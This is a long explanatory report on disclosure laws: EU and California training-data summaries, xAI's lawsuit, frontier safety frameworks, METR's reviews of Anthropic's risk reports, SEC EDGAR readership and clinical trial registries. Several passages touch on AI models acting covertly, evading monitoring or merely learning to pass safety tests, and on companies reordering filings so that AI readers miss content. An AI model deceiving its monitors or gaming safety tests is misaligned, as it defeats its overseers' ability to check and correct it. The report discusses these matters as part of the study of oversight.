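Large providers must list the top 10% of the domains they scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken. If a company scraped a million domains, it would have to list 100,000. An illustrator whose site was among the other 900,000 could not learn from the summary that the company had used her work.

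Providers publish the summaries themselves, in the same place as the model. The public database set up by the AI Act is for high-risk systems, so readers have to search for each provider's summaries.

### A search for summaries in January 2026

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for every such summary published by January 2026. They used search engines and AI search tools, then manually checked model release pages, companies' legal pages and technical reports. They started with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI, and found no summaries from them. Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv that they were still working out what the law required.

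The researchers then searched an index of open-source models and found four summaries, all from smaller organisations. They also found a "data summary" for Microsoft's Phi-4 model that resembled the template but did not mention the AI Act. They assessed it anyway, because a reader looking for the summary would probably take it for one.

To grade the five documents, they split the template into 242 questions, asking separately, for example, whether a summary gave the provider's name and whether it gave the provider's contact details. Each answer earned 1, 0.5 or 0, and questions they considered more important carried more weight. They left out questions that did not apply to a model. If a section has two questions, one with three times the weight of the other, a summary that answers the important one partly and the other fully scores (3 × 0.5 + 1 × 1) / 4, or 62.5%.

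| Model | Publisher | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

"Transparency" here means that the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and "usefulness" means that people can obtain the document and understand it. Microsoft's document left out whole sections. When asked whether it had trained the model on public data, Microsoft wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

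Small differences between the scores mean little. The paper describes each overall score as an average of the section scores, but the published overall scores do not match those averages. Averaging the sections would give SmolLM3 about 70% for usefulness and Bielik about 83%, which reverses their order. Some developers also had an easier task than others. Bria, for example, trained its model only on licensed data, for which the template calls for relatively little information. The researchers could only read the documents, so a high score does not show that a summary is true.

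The researchers wrote to the four organisations that had published a labelled summary. Only the Apertus team replied, but it accepted the criticisms and promised to take them into account in its next summary. So outsiders read this disclosure, and the publisher planned to change its disclosure in response, but not its training data.

A compliance rate can't be calculated from five documents, because nobody has a list of all the models the duty covers. The absence of the six large developers is easier to interpret than a missing bias audit in New York, because they plainly make general-purpose models and many large developers had released updated ones since August 2025. A company might still argue that an update is only a modified version of an older model, and older models have until 2027 to comply. Blankvoort and colleagues were unsure how the rules apply to modified models. They searched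 more than six months before the AI Office could fine anyone, so their findings don't cover how the large developers behaved once enforcement began.

### California's training data law

California's AB 2013 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of generative AI systems that Californians can use, whether or not they pay. Each developer must post a "high-level summary" of its training datasets on its website. According to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a guide by an advocacy group that supports the law, the summary has to cover:

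- where the data came from, who owns it and why the developer used it
- roughly how much there is
- whether it includes copyrighted material or personal information
- when the developer collected it and first used it
- how the developer processed it, and whether it used synthetic data.

California's bill originally required more detail. According to Shen and colleagues, "a description" of the data became "a high-level summary", and exact numbers became general ranges, after industry groups objected that the terms were vague and that the disclosures would expose trade secrets. Unlike the EU, California has no template for the disclosures. Shen and colleagues compared the postings of three large developers and found that they interpreted the law quite differently.

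OpenAI posted a short document saying that the company uses publicly available data, data from partners, data from its users, trainers and researchers, and synthetic data. The document also says that OpenAI takes steps to reduce the amount of personal information and that users can opt out of having their data used for training. Google posted a similarly brief statement covering all its generative AI, from Search and YouTube to Gemini. It acknowledges more openly than OpenAI's that the datasets may include copyrighted material and that some contain personal information. Anthropic gave the most detail. It tried to address every item on the law's list and described some of its methods for acquiring and processing data.

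Shen and colleagues judge that none of the three is specific enough to protect anyone's copyright or personal data. Google, for example, states that its data "may include" copyrighted material. That is true of almost any large collection of web pages, so a photographer can't learn from it whether her photographs are included. Similarly, after American law required food labels to declare sesame, companies began to declare it on more products, because they were less likely to be punished for declaring too much than too little.

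### xAI's lawsuit against California

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued California's attorney general on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. It argued that AB 2013 takes its property by destroying trade secrets, forces it to speak in breach of the First Amendment, and is too vague to follow. In its words, quoted in Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*, the law "hands competitors a roadmap" to how it develops and trains its models. xAI also argued that the information would be of little value to consumers, so that only its rivals would benefit.

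On 5 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He accepted that xAI had a right to sue, partly because the state would not rule out enforcing the law against it, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. But to win on trade secrets, xAI had to show that the specific facts it would have to publish were valuable because its competitors did not know them. In the order, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), he criticised the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. He decided only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, and did not rule on whether the law is constitutional, according to the law firm Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator*.

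xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and filed its opening brief in May. Supporters of the law had until 22 July to file theirs, and CAIDP expected a ruling later in 2026.

Much of the appeal depends on what kind of speech a training data summary is. American courts are more lenient toward laws that require factual statements about a product than toward other compelled speech, as long as the statements are uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), which 28 scholars and civil society groups joined, argues that AB 2013 is "the functional equivalent of an ingredient label". The law does not require developers to disclose the datasets or the source code. The brief also responds to the claim that consumers have no use for the information. Parents, for instance, may want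 to know whether a developer trained a chatbot on datasets known to contain child abuse images, and a company buying AI software may want to know whether it could be sued.

The people in the brief's opening examples might plausibly want this information, but the examples are not evidence that anyone has read OpenAI's summary and acted on it. CAIDP argues that removing dangerous material from the training data is probably the best safeguard against AI-assisted chemical or biological weapons, and that without disclosure nobody can tell whether a company has removed it. That may be right, but a summary as general as Google's would not show whether it had.

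xAI and its opponents are in some sense arguing about two different laws. A summary vague enough to be useless to competitors is probably useless to copyright holders as well, while one that listed every source could help both. OpenAI's and Google's postings suggest that companies can meet the law, or at least try to, without giving much away. That weakens xAI's trade secret claim, but it weakens the case for the law too.

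### The three "disclosure fallacies"

Shen and colleagues, writing just as AB 2013 took effect, argue that policies on training data commonly suffer from three fallacies. Each is a gap between what legislators want and what a disclosure law can deliver.

The specification gap is the difference between a law's goal and the information it requires. Shen and colleagues distinguish several levels of disclosure. The lowest is a description of the data, which is roughly what AB 2013 and the EU summary require. The next is membership access, which lets someone submit a document, such as a novel, and learn whether it was in the training data. Higher levels give access to a sample of the data or to all of it. A novelist who wants to know whether a company used her book needs membership access, which neither law provides. Someone checking whether the data fairly represents the population needs at least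 a large random sample.

Membership access might also ease the conflict over trade secrets, because the novelist could ask about her own book without seeing the rest of the list. But competitors could send queries too, and Shen and colleagues warn that such a service would be expensive and might reveal how a company trains its models.

Enforcement is lacking both in getting companies to publish and in checking what they publish. AB 2013 does not specify who enforces it. The attorney general can probably bring cases under California's general unfair competition law, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Private parties can also sue, but they must show that they lost money because of the missing disclosure. A novelist would have to tie such a loss to the company's failure to disclose that it used her book, although her real grievance is the use itself. If the company did publish a candid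 summary, it could help her lawyers bring a copyright claim for much more than the fine for not publishing. New York employers with poor bias audits face much the same choice, since publishing the results could expose them to a lawsuit larger than the fine for withholding them.

Even experts find it difficult to check the summaries of training data. A model can memorise a passage without ever producing it, so failing to get the passage out of the model is weak evidence that it wasn't in the training data. A model can also complete a text word for word without having trained on it, by combining fragments of similar texts, as Ken Liu and colleagues showed. Inspecting the data directly is of limited help, because a search for exact phrases will miss a paraphrase or a translation. Data owners can plant unusual strings of text in their work and test later whether a model recognises them, but they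 have to do this before the company collects the data.

The impact gap arises when information doesn't change behaviour. Consumers may not understand a summary of training data, and they may have no alternative if every good model has trained on much of the internet. Companies may also reword their descriptions instead of changing their data. Shen and colleagues therefore want disclosures designed for intermediaries.

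The evidence so far fits the first gap best, since three large companies tried to comply with AB 2013 and none produced anything a copyright holder could use. The evidence on the second is more complicated. The EU's penalties are far larger than California's, yet in January 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all posted something for California and nothing that researchers could find for the EU. One explanation is timing, because California could in principle enforce its law from the first day and the AI Office could not. Another is that California requires only a short statement, which is easy to write, whereas the EU template requires a list of websites that a copyright lawyer could use. If so, California's weak requirements contributed to its high publication rate.

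There is little evidence either way on the third gap. The known readers of both kinds of summary are mostly researchers, reporters and campaigners checking whether companies had obeyed the law. There seems to be no record of a consumer switching products, or a developer changing its data, because of a summary. But the laws are new, and calling these problems "fallacies" may make them sound more permanent than they are. The Apertus summary suggests that a developer can fill in the EU template well, at least if it has nothing to hide about its sources.

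### Safety frameworks in California and New York

California's SB 53 concerns what a model might do, regardless of its training data. It took effect on the same day as AB 2013 and applies to "frontier developers", which train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Outsiders can easily name the biggest frontier developers, but they may struggle to tell whether a smaller company is one because developers rarely publish how much computing power they use.

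A large frontier developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The developer must follow its framework, review it every year, and explain any significant change within 30 days. When it releases a new model, it must publish a report that summarises its risk assessments and the role of any outside evaluators.

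Other information goes only to the state. Developers must report serious safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and large developers must regularly send the office summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law exempts these documents from public records requests. In published documents, developers can black out trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but they must describe what they removed and keep the original for five years.

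The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This ban may matter more than the duty to publish, because it covers voluntary statements too.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, covers much the same companies as SB 53, after amendments that brought it closer to that law. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and fines can reach $3 million for repeat violations. The act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, so it has not yet produced any disclosures.

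The largest developers have published frameworks under SB 53. xAI's is dated 30 December 2025, two days before the deadline. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI also publish "system cards" or "model cards" with each major model, which can serve as the release reports the law requires. They published these cards before 2026 too, so the cards are weak evidence that SB 53 has increased publication. But under SB 53, a company can now break the law by ignoring its own framework.

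In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating its own framework. OpenAI had rated its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as high-risk for cybersecurity, and the group said OpenAI had released it without the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that the framework called for. OpenAI replied that the framework was ambiguously worded and required those safeguards only for models that could also act independently for long periods. It is unclear whether the attorney general has acted on the complaint. Outsiders could make the accusation only because OpenAI had published both the framework and the model's risk rating.

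Companies can also write their frameworks with this danger in mind. Anthropic wrote a separate "frontier compliance framework" to go alongside its long-standing Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of safety commitments. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer who campaigns for AI safety laws, called the new document weaker and said it contains no binding provisions on the use of models inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the arrangement as necessary for flexibility. Using separate documents for ambitions and legal duties lets a company be more candid about its ambitions, but it also lets the company choose which promises the state can enforce.

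### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

The most detailed public account of these risks at any developer does not seem to be legally required. Anthropic published its first such report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, in October 2025. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues describe it as practice for possible future obligations under Anthropic's own Responsible Scaling Policy. SB 53 does not require companies to publish a report of this kind.

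Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, devotes well over 50 pages to the danger that its models are misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their developers did not intend. Its argument rests on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that the misbehaviour Anthropic already knows about would do little harm, and that monitoring would probably stop most other misbehaviour. The report also includes a review of the argument written by Anthropic's own model, Claude.

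METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models, read the internal version, which contains material that Anthropic removed before publication. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models not yet being capable enough and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. If they are right, the risk could stop being low as soon as the models improve.

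Examples that appeared only in the internal version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The redactions therefore made Anthropic's safeguards look better to public readers than to someone who had read everything, whether or not Anthropic intended this.

Jurkovic and colleagues call their review "relatively lightweight", and they relied entirely on the report without seeing the underlying data. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or stop METR from publishing it, but did neither. METR says none of its conclusions changed during Anthropic's checks.

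### Evidence the public cannot see

METR had much more access for two further studies in November 2026, but the public saw less of the evidence. Both studies examined how far AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

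One difference between the public and private risk reports did become public. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic publicly described a significant speed-up in its research from AI, but one short of a doubling. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and said it was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Both versions can be accurate, but readers of the public one could reasonably have believed that the company was more certain than it was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

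Anthropic's reasons for the redactions are partly about safety and partly commercial, and outsiders cannot separate the two. Publishing a method that speeds up AI research would help competitors and could also leave everyone with less time to make the resulting systems safe. Anthropic's argument for secrecy is stronger than xAI's because it concerns specific technical evidence and because Anthropic let an outside evaluator read what it withheld.

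The AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that other researchers should be able to see companies' evidence about AI risk. Financial auditors can work in private because settled rules specify what a company's accounts should contain. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and a model that does well on a safety test may only have learned to pass it. An evaluator who approves a company's private evidence is therefore giving an opinion, and other researchers cannot develop better standards unless they can see and criticise the evidence behind it.

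METR's terms in November were a partial compromise. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's assessment, but METR could disclose that information had been removed and say whether its findings depended significantly on it. METR also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore tell which of METR's conclusions they are taking on trust, but they still cannot check its reasoning about the missing evidence.

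## Company filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, publishes server logs for the website where listed companies file their reports. This makes company filings the best case for measuring how much people read mandated disclosures. OpenAI, for example, does not publish its server logs, so outsiders cannot tell how many people have opened its training data summary.

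### What listed companies must file

An American company with listed shares must file a detailed annual report, the 10-K, and a shorter report, the 10-Q, for each of the first three quarters of its financial year. When something important happens in between, such as a takeover, the company files an 8-K. The 10-K contains audited accounts and many pages of prose about the business and the risks it faces.

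Companies file through EDGAR, an online system where anyone can read filings from the mid-1990s onwards for free. According to the SEC's *Accessing EDGAR Data*, the system accepts filings from 6 a.m. to 10 p.m. Eastern time on business days and holds some late ones until the next business day. It receives more than 3,000 filings a day on average. The largest companies have had to label the figures in their accounts in a machine-readable format called XBRL since 2009, and the rest had to do so by 2011. The labels identify what each figure measures, its currency and the period it covers.

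Outsiders can easily see whether a company has filed its annual report, because they know which companies are listed and when the reports are due. A company that will be late must file a notice. Null compliance is more of a problem for 8-Ks and risk warnings, because the company decides whether an event or a risk is important enough to report.

### How researchers separate people from robots

The SEC began publishing its logs of visits to company filings online after Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald, finance professors at Notre Dame, filed a public records request for them in 2013. Each entry in the older logs gives the time, the document and a partly masked internet address, according to the SEC's list of variables. The masking hides the visitor's identity but lets researchers follow one address from day to day.

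The SEC's *EDGAR Log File Data Sets* (2015), a page it still updates, offers logs for January 2003 to June 2017 and for 19 May 2020 to 30 June 2025. Logs for the period in between are "no longer available". The newer set omits some information included in the older one, partly because the SEC considers that information protected under the freedom of information law that led to the logs' publication.

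Much of the traffic comes from software that downloads filings in bulk. Some programs identify themselves as crawlers, but most probably do not, so researchers have to guess from an address's behaviour. Loughran and McDonald, on the University of Notre Dame's *EDGAR Server Log* page, classify an address as a robot on any day when it makes 50 or more downloads. *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening?* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) instead uses the number of companies whose filings an address downloads, and *Information acquisition and expected returns* (Li and Sun, 2017) adds limits on download speed.

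| Researchers | An address is a robot if it makes |
|---|---|
| Loughran and McDonald | 50 or more downloads in a day |
| Cao and colleagues | Downloads from more than 50 companies in a day |
| Li and Sun | Downloads from more than 50 companies or more than 500 requests in a day, or more than 25 requests or 3 companies in a minute |

An analyst who opens 60 documents from ten companies in a day counts as a robot under Loughran and McDonald's rule, but as a human under the other two as long as she does not open the documents too quickly.

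Ryans, in *Using the EDGAR log file data set*, compared three methods of separating human users from automated ones. The methods agreed on 96% of users, but their counts of human views for a sample of annual reports differed by up to 27%. The users they disagreed about probably open many filings, so they appear often among the readers of any one report. Counting repeat views by the same user can also bias the total by up to 36%. A difference of a few requests between two companies' reports therefore means very little.

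### How many people open an annual report

*The Use of EDGAR Filings by Investors* (Loughran and McDonald, 2017) found from the EDGAR logs for 2003 to 2012 that investors requested the average listed company's annual report only 28.4 times in total immediately after it came out. That figure covers the day of filing and the day after, according to a passage quoted in Advisor Perspectives' *Who Reads Financial Reports?* (2018). The median listed company had nine requests on the filing day alone.

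Filings from companies without publicly traded shares received almost as many requests as filings from companies with them, which is odd if most readers are choosing shares. Loughran and McDonald concluded that investors generally do not study companies' businesses and accounts before buying. The commentary in Advisor Perspectives answered the question in its title with "Nobody!"

General Electric's finance chief had said that the company's 2013 annual report was downloaded only 800 times from its own website in a year. Li and Sun found 21,987 downloads of the same report in the EDGAR logs for the year after filing, more than 27 times as many. Only 4,325 of these came in the first two months. General Electric was one of the best-known companies in the country, so its report is not typical, but the example shows that a count covering only one website or a few days can miss many downloads.

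A small group of users does most of the reading. Drake, Roulstone and Thornock (2015), in *The Determinants and Consequences of Information Acquisition via EDGAR*, found that between 2008 and 2011 the average user visited the SEC's EDGAR database very few times per quarter, while a small subset visited almost daily and opened many filings. Users looked at a company's filings more when it corrected its accounts, announced its earnings or made an acquisition, and when its shares had done badly.

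Ariannezhad, Yahya and colleagues (2022) analyzed the logs of visits to company filings from 2003 to 2017 in *Understanding Financial Information Seeking Behavior from User Interactions with Company Filings*. More than half of the users visited only once, and the most active 10% made about 75% of all visits. Half of that 10% looked at six companies or fewer. However, a "user" in these studies is an internet address. A home connection's address can change, so one regular reader may be counted as several one-time users, and people in an office may share one address and be counted as a single user.

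These counts are all out of date. Nobody seems to have used the 2020 to 2025 logs to update the figure of 28.4. A new figure would be harder to interpret because investors now have more ways to read a filing without visiting EDGAR.

### Readers who do not appear in the logs

Investors can get filings from companies' own websites, Yahoo Finance, and data vendors such as Bloomberg and FactSet. Du and Tang (2025), in *Cognitive Load and Information Processing in Financial Markets*, note that a vendor may download a file once and serve hundreds of clients. If 27 people open a report on EDGAR and 300 more read it through a vendor that downloaded it once, the report has 327 readers, but EDGAR's log shows 28 requests. Researchers who want to count people will usually count only 27, because a vendor that copies every new filing looks like a robot and they remove its requests.

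*Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?* (2026) examines a commercial AI research agent that searches filings through a paid third-party index. The researchers repeated its searches on the SEC's own search engine. Among the 40 searches that returned results from both, 21 returned identical sets of documents, and the SEC's engine found 90% of the main documents that the paid index had found. The agent's customers can therefore use much the same filings without sending the SEC any requests.

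*Generative AI and Investor Processing of Financial Information* (Blankespoor, Croom and Grant, 2024) reports a survey of 2,175 ordinary investors. Nearly half said they used generative AI, mainly to gather and interpret information. We do not know how many of their questions led the software to a company filing, and reading a chatbot's summary of a filing is not quite the same as reading the filing itself.

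Software already accounted for most visits to EDGAR before chatbots. In *Market Efficiency When Machines Access Information*, Barbopoulos, Dai and colleagues (2026) counted views of 8-Ks, the forms companies file to report important events. Machine downloads rose from 0.57 million in 2008 to 8.78 million in 2016, while human views stayed at around 0.3 million a year, so by 2016 there were about 29 machine downloads for each human view. Some of these machines belonged to funds that trade on the information, but others may have stored files that no one used.

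### Whether a few readers can move prices

Low readership would matter less if the few readers had enough money to move share prices, because everyone who traded afterwards would get a price that partly reflected the filing, even if they had not read it. An intermediary such as a hedge fund can pass on information this way by buying shares, without having to publish anything.

Li and Sun tested whether unusual interest in a company's filings predicts its share price. They estimated how many visitors each company's filings would normally attract, given the company's size, trading volume, volatility and the number of analysts who follow it. They ranked companies by how far the actual number exceeded the estimate. Buying shares in the top tenth and selling those in the bottom tenth would have earned 0.52% to 0.82% a month, after adjusting for common explanations of share returns. When bigger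 companies counted for more, the return fell to about 0.3% and was mostly insignificant, so the effect comes largely from small companies.

Hedge funds tended to buy shares in companies whose filings had unusually many visitors in the previous quarter, while mutual funds did not. Drake, Johnson and colleagues (2020), in *Is There Information Content in Information Acquisition?*, matched some of the addresses to institutions and similarly found that downloads by hedge funds and investment banks predicted a company's performance better than downloads by retail investors did. But these investors may have opened the filings because they already had a reason to like the company, so the filings could have confirmed their decisions without causing them.

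NBER's *Are Investors Inattentive to SEC-Mandated Corporate Reports?* summarises research showing that changes in the wording of annual reports predict later share returns. When investors downloaded this year's report together with last year's, prices responded more strongly at first and moved less afterwards. We would expect this if some readers compare the two reports and trade on the differences, while everyone else takes months to notice them.

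The best evidence that people use filings comes from changes in access unrelated to the filings' content. The dissertation *Essays on digital financial reporting* studies outages of EDGAR's servers. Even short outages significantly reduced liquidity, meaning it became harder to trade shares without shifting the price. The outages should have had no effect on liquidity if nobody used the filings.

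The SEC's introduction of EDGAR in the 1990s was a larger test. Investors could already get company filings, but usually at a high cost, and the SEC moved companies onto the new system in stages. *The Real Effects of Modern Information Technologies* (Goldstein, Yang and Zuo, 2023) found that the move made companies' shares more liquid and made it cheaper for companies to raise money from shareholders, which led them to raise more. The companies' operating performance also improved, which fits the idea that managers do better when more outsiders are watching. Making existing disclosures easier to find therefore seems to have changed what companies did, and few of the disclosures about algorithms have been shown to have that effect.

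Machine readers also seem to help prices adjust. Barbopoulos and colleagues found that delayed price movement in the days after an 8-K was smaller when machines running on commercial cloud services viewed the filing more often. To test whether the machines were responsible, they examined unplanned outages at cloud providers and found that prices adjusted less efficiently afterward. But as they acknowledge, an outage can also disrupt trading systems and news services, so the test does not isolate the effect of reading EDGAR. The link between machine views and price adjustment was strongest for filings full of numbers and weaker for those that relied on narrative, at least with the software used from 2003 to 2016.

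Low download counts are therefore poor evidence that financial filings are useless. They may be better evidence that an employer's bias audit is useless, because no vendor is known to redistribute bias audits to hundreds of paying clients, and a job applicant who reads one cannot make money by trading on it.

### Using the logs to decide what companies must file

Some American legislators wanted to exempt small companies from XBRL, arguing in part that investors in those companies did not use the files. *Are XBRL files being accessed?* checked this against the logs. Between mid-2012 and early 2015, users accessed 5,016 filings by 880 small companies about 12.5 million times, and 61% of these accesses were to the XBRL files.

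That is about 2,500 accesses per filing over more than two years, which is not comparable with Loughran and McDonald's 28.4 over two days. XBRL also inflates the count. Li and Sun note that when a reader browses such a filing interactively, each click on a different footnote creates a new log entry. The 61% may overstate how many people preferred XBRL, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody used it.

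A similar argument now concerns quarterly reports. In May 2026 the SEC proposed letting companies report every six months instead, according to Newsfile's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Permit Optional Semiannual Reporting by Public Companies* (2026). In *SEC proposes making quarterly reporting optional*, the law firm Davis Polk said it did not expect final rules before the end of the year. *Essays on digital financial reporting* found that users request quarterly reports more often and more urgently than annual ones, and that software makes a growing share of those requests. Investors would evidently notice if the reports stopped, but we can't tell from the request logs whether they would make worse decisions.

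If New York's city council wanted to repeal its bias audit requirement because nobody reads the results, neither side could produce a count.

### How companies write for machines

Companies know that software reads their filings, and some have changed how they write. Cao and colleagues found that companies that could expect more machine downloads produced filings that were easier for software to process. Human downloads had no meaningful relationship with ease of processing, which suggests the companies were writing for machines. Trades also followed sooner after publication when a filing had many machine downloads, especially if software could process it easily.

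One of their tests uses a list of negative words that Loughran and McDonald published in 2011. Programs that judge whether a report is optimistic often count its negative words, and until then they mostly relied on a general psychological dictionary from Harvard. The new list was made for financial documents, and both researchers and investment firms adopted it. If companies were writing for machines, those with many machine readers should have started to avoid the words on the new list, but not the words that only the Harvard dictionary treated as negative.

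Cao and colleagues found that companies with many machine readers and companies with few used such words in similar ways up to 2010. Afterwards, those with many machine readers cut their use of words on the new list relative to the others. Something else that happened to these companies in 2011 could explain the change, but only if it affected their use of one list of words and not the other. Managers at companies with many machine readers also sounded more positive and excited on calls with investors, as measured by voice-analysis software.

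Language models may be harder to mislead by changing a few words, but they have other weaknesses. Bloomberg Government's *Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed Financial Filings* (2026) reports that some companies now draft filings so that AI is more likely to miss or play down what executives don't want to highlight. Bradford Levy of the University of Chicago has his students practise this by reordering the sections of a disclosure without rewriting them. Reordering can work because some models give less weight to the middle of a long document. Other students then try to undo the bias. The article does not name a company that has done this, so we cannot tell how common it is.

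A standard machine-readable format lets intermediaries process thousands of documents, but it also lets publishers see exactly what those intermediaries will measure. An employer that knew researchers would scan bias audits only for ratios below 0.8 would have a reason to choose data or groupings that avoided such ratios.

### What companies tell investors about AI

AI has become a common subject in annual reports. A review of reports by companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, found that mentions of AI rose sharply between the 2019 and 2024 financial years, according to the newsletter Securities Docket. The number of mentions does not measure how useful the statements are, because a company's account of how its software wrongly refused customers counts the same as a boilerplate sentence about AI being "new and evolving".

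Companies have reasons to prefer vague wording. A general warning that AI could cause harm is almost always true and may help in court if something later goes wrong, whereas a specific claim can turn out to be false. Google's statement that its training data "may include" copyrighted material is similarly unlikely to be false. Comparing the wording across years and companies could help identify boilerplate, since a warning that never changes is unlikely to describe what a company is doing with AI now.

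The SEC has acted against some false claims about AI. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a total of $400,000 after the SEC found that they had exaggerated their use of AI. In January 2025 it found that Presto Automation had misled investors, partly in its filings, about software that takes orders at drive-through restaurants. Presto had claimed that the software eliminated the need for people to take orders, when most orders still needed human help. The SEC did not fine Presto. All three cases concerned exaggerated claims. An investor would find it much harder to discover that a company had left out a risk.

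Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, want the SEC to spell out which AI activities and risks companies should disclose. They would also require an 8-K for AI incidents, including major outages and errors that force a company to compensate many customers. Their model is a 2023 rule that gives companies four days to report a serious cyberattack. A list of incidents would leave companies less room to decide what counts as important, and so reduce null compliance.

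SEC chairman Paul Atkins is considering cutting back what companies must say about risks and executive pay. Officials argue that long reports are expensive to produce and discourage companies from listing their shares. Andrew Behar, who runs the shareholder advocacy group As You Sow, told Bloomberg Government that the SEC was trying to suppress information just when "we can finally handle a lot more information". Levy also thinks AI is making the length of filings less important.

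An experiment by Du and Tang partly supports that view. They asked six AI models 432 questions about figures in company filings and supplied the evidence in twelve ways. The models answered 47.2% of the questions correctly when a keyword search selected passages from the ordinary web version of a filing, 99.5% when the researchers supplied exactly the right passage, and 99.6% when they supplied the same facts in XBRL. The models could read the filings almost perfectly but often failed because the search missed the right passage, which is more likely in a long document. The questions were all about numbers, so the experiment did not test how well AI can find the one informative sentence in twenty pages of risk warnings.

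## Clinical trial registries and mortgage lending data

American data on clinical trials and mortgages, like company filings, are much older than any disclosure about algorithms, and researchers have done far more work with them. One mandate requires the organisations that run certain trials to post results on a public registry, and the other requires lenders to report the mortgage applications they receive. Both took years to become as useful as they are now, partly because early versions left out information that outsiders needed.

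### Registering trials before the results are known

A clinical trial tests a treatment on volunteers. If companies and universities publish only successful trials, doctors will think treatments work better than they do. *Beyond Trial Registration* (Sim and Detmer, 2005) gives the example of GlaxoSmithKline, which in 2004 settled a $2.5 million lawsuit over trial results it had suppressed. Those results showed that the company's antidepressant Paxil increased suicidal thoughts in children.

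A clinical trial registry records that a trial exists before its results are known, so outsiders can notice if the results never appear. The US government opened ClinicalTrials.gov in 2000. It listed 118,602 trials by January 2012 (Kirillova, 2012, *Results and Outcome Reporting In ClinicalTrials.gov, What Makes it Happen?*) and 316,342 by September 2019.

Researchers have a strong reason to register trials even when no law makes them. In 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which includes the editors of The Lancet and the New England Journal of Medicine, announced that from 2005 its members' journals would publish a trial only if researchers had registered it before the first patient enrolled. The rule applies to trials anywhere in the world, and a journal can check compliance in a minute by looking up the registration number. A researcher who ignores the rule may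 be unable to publish years of work in a leading journal.

Some trials are still published without advance registration. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* examined 1,091 trials that reached their primary completion dates between 2014 and 2017. Researchers had registered 698 of them in advance and published articles about 750, so at least 52 were published without advance registration, though perhaps in journals that don't follow the rule. The rule does not require researchers to post results on the registry, and only 46% of these trials had results there.

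The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 made posting trial results a legal duty. A trial's sponsor, the organisation responsible for it, must normally post a table of results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of the "primary completion date", when researchers take the last measurement of the main outcome. The law broadly covers trials that have a link to the United States and test a product regulated by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It excludes small early safety trials (phase 1) and feasibility studies of medical devices.

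Many trials therefore fall outside the American law. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found 1,468 trials without results on the registry in October 2020, of which only four appeared to break the law. The true number of violations was probably higher, because a federal court had ruled that February that the law also covered trials from 2007 to 2017, and the study's data did not yet reflect the ruling.

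### How TrialsTracker finds overdue trials

For the law's first ten years, outsiders often could not tell whether a trial with missing results violated it. They disagreed about which trials the law covered, and two early attempts to calculate a compliance rate included trials that turned out to be exempt. Federal regulations that took effect in January 2017 largely solved the problem by defining coverage by criteria that match fields in the registry, such as a trial's phase and location.

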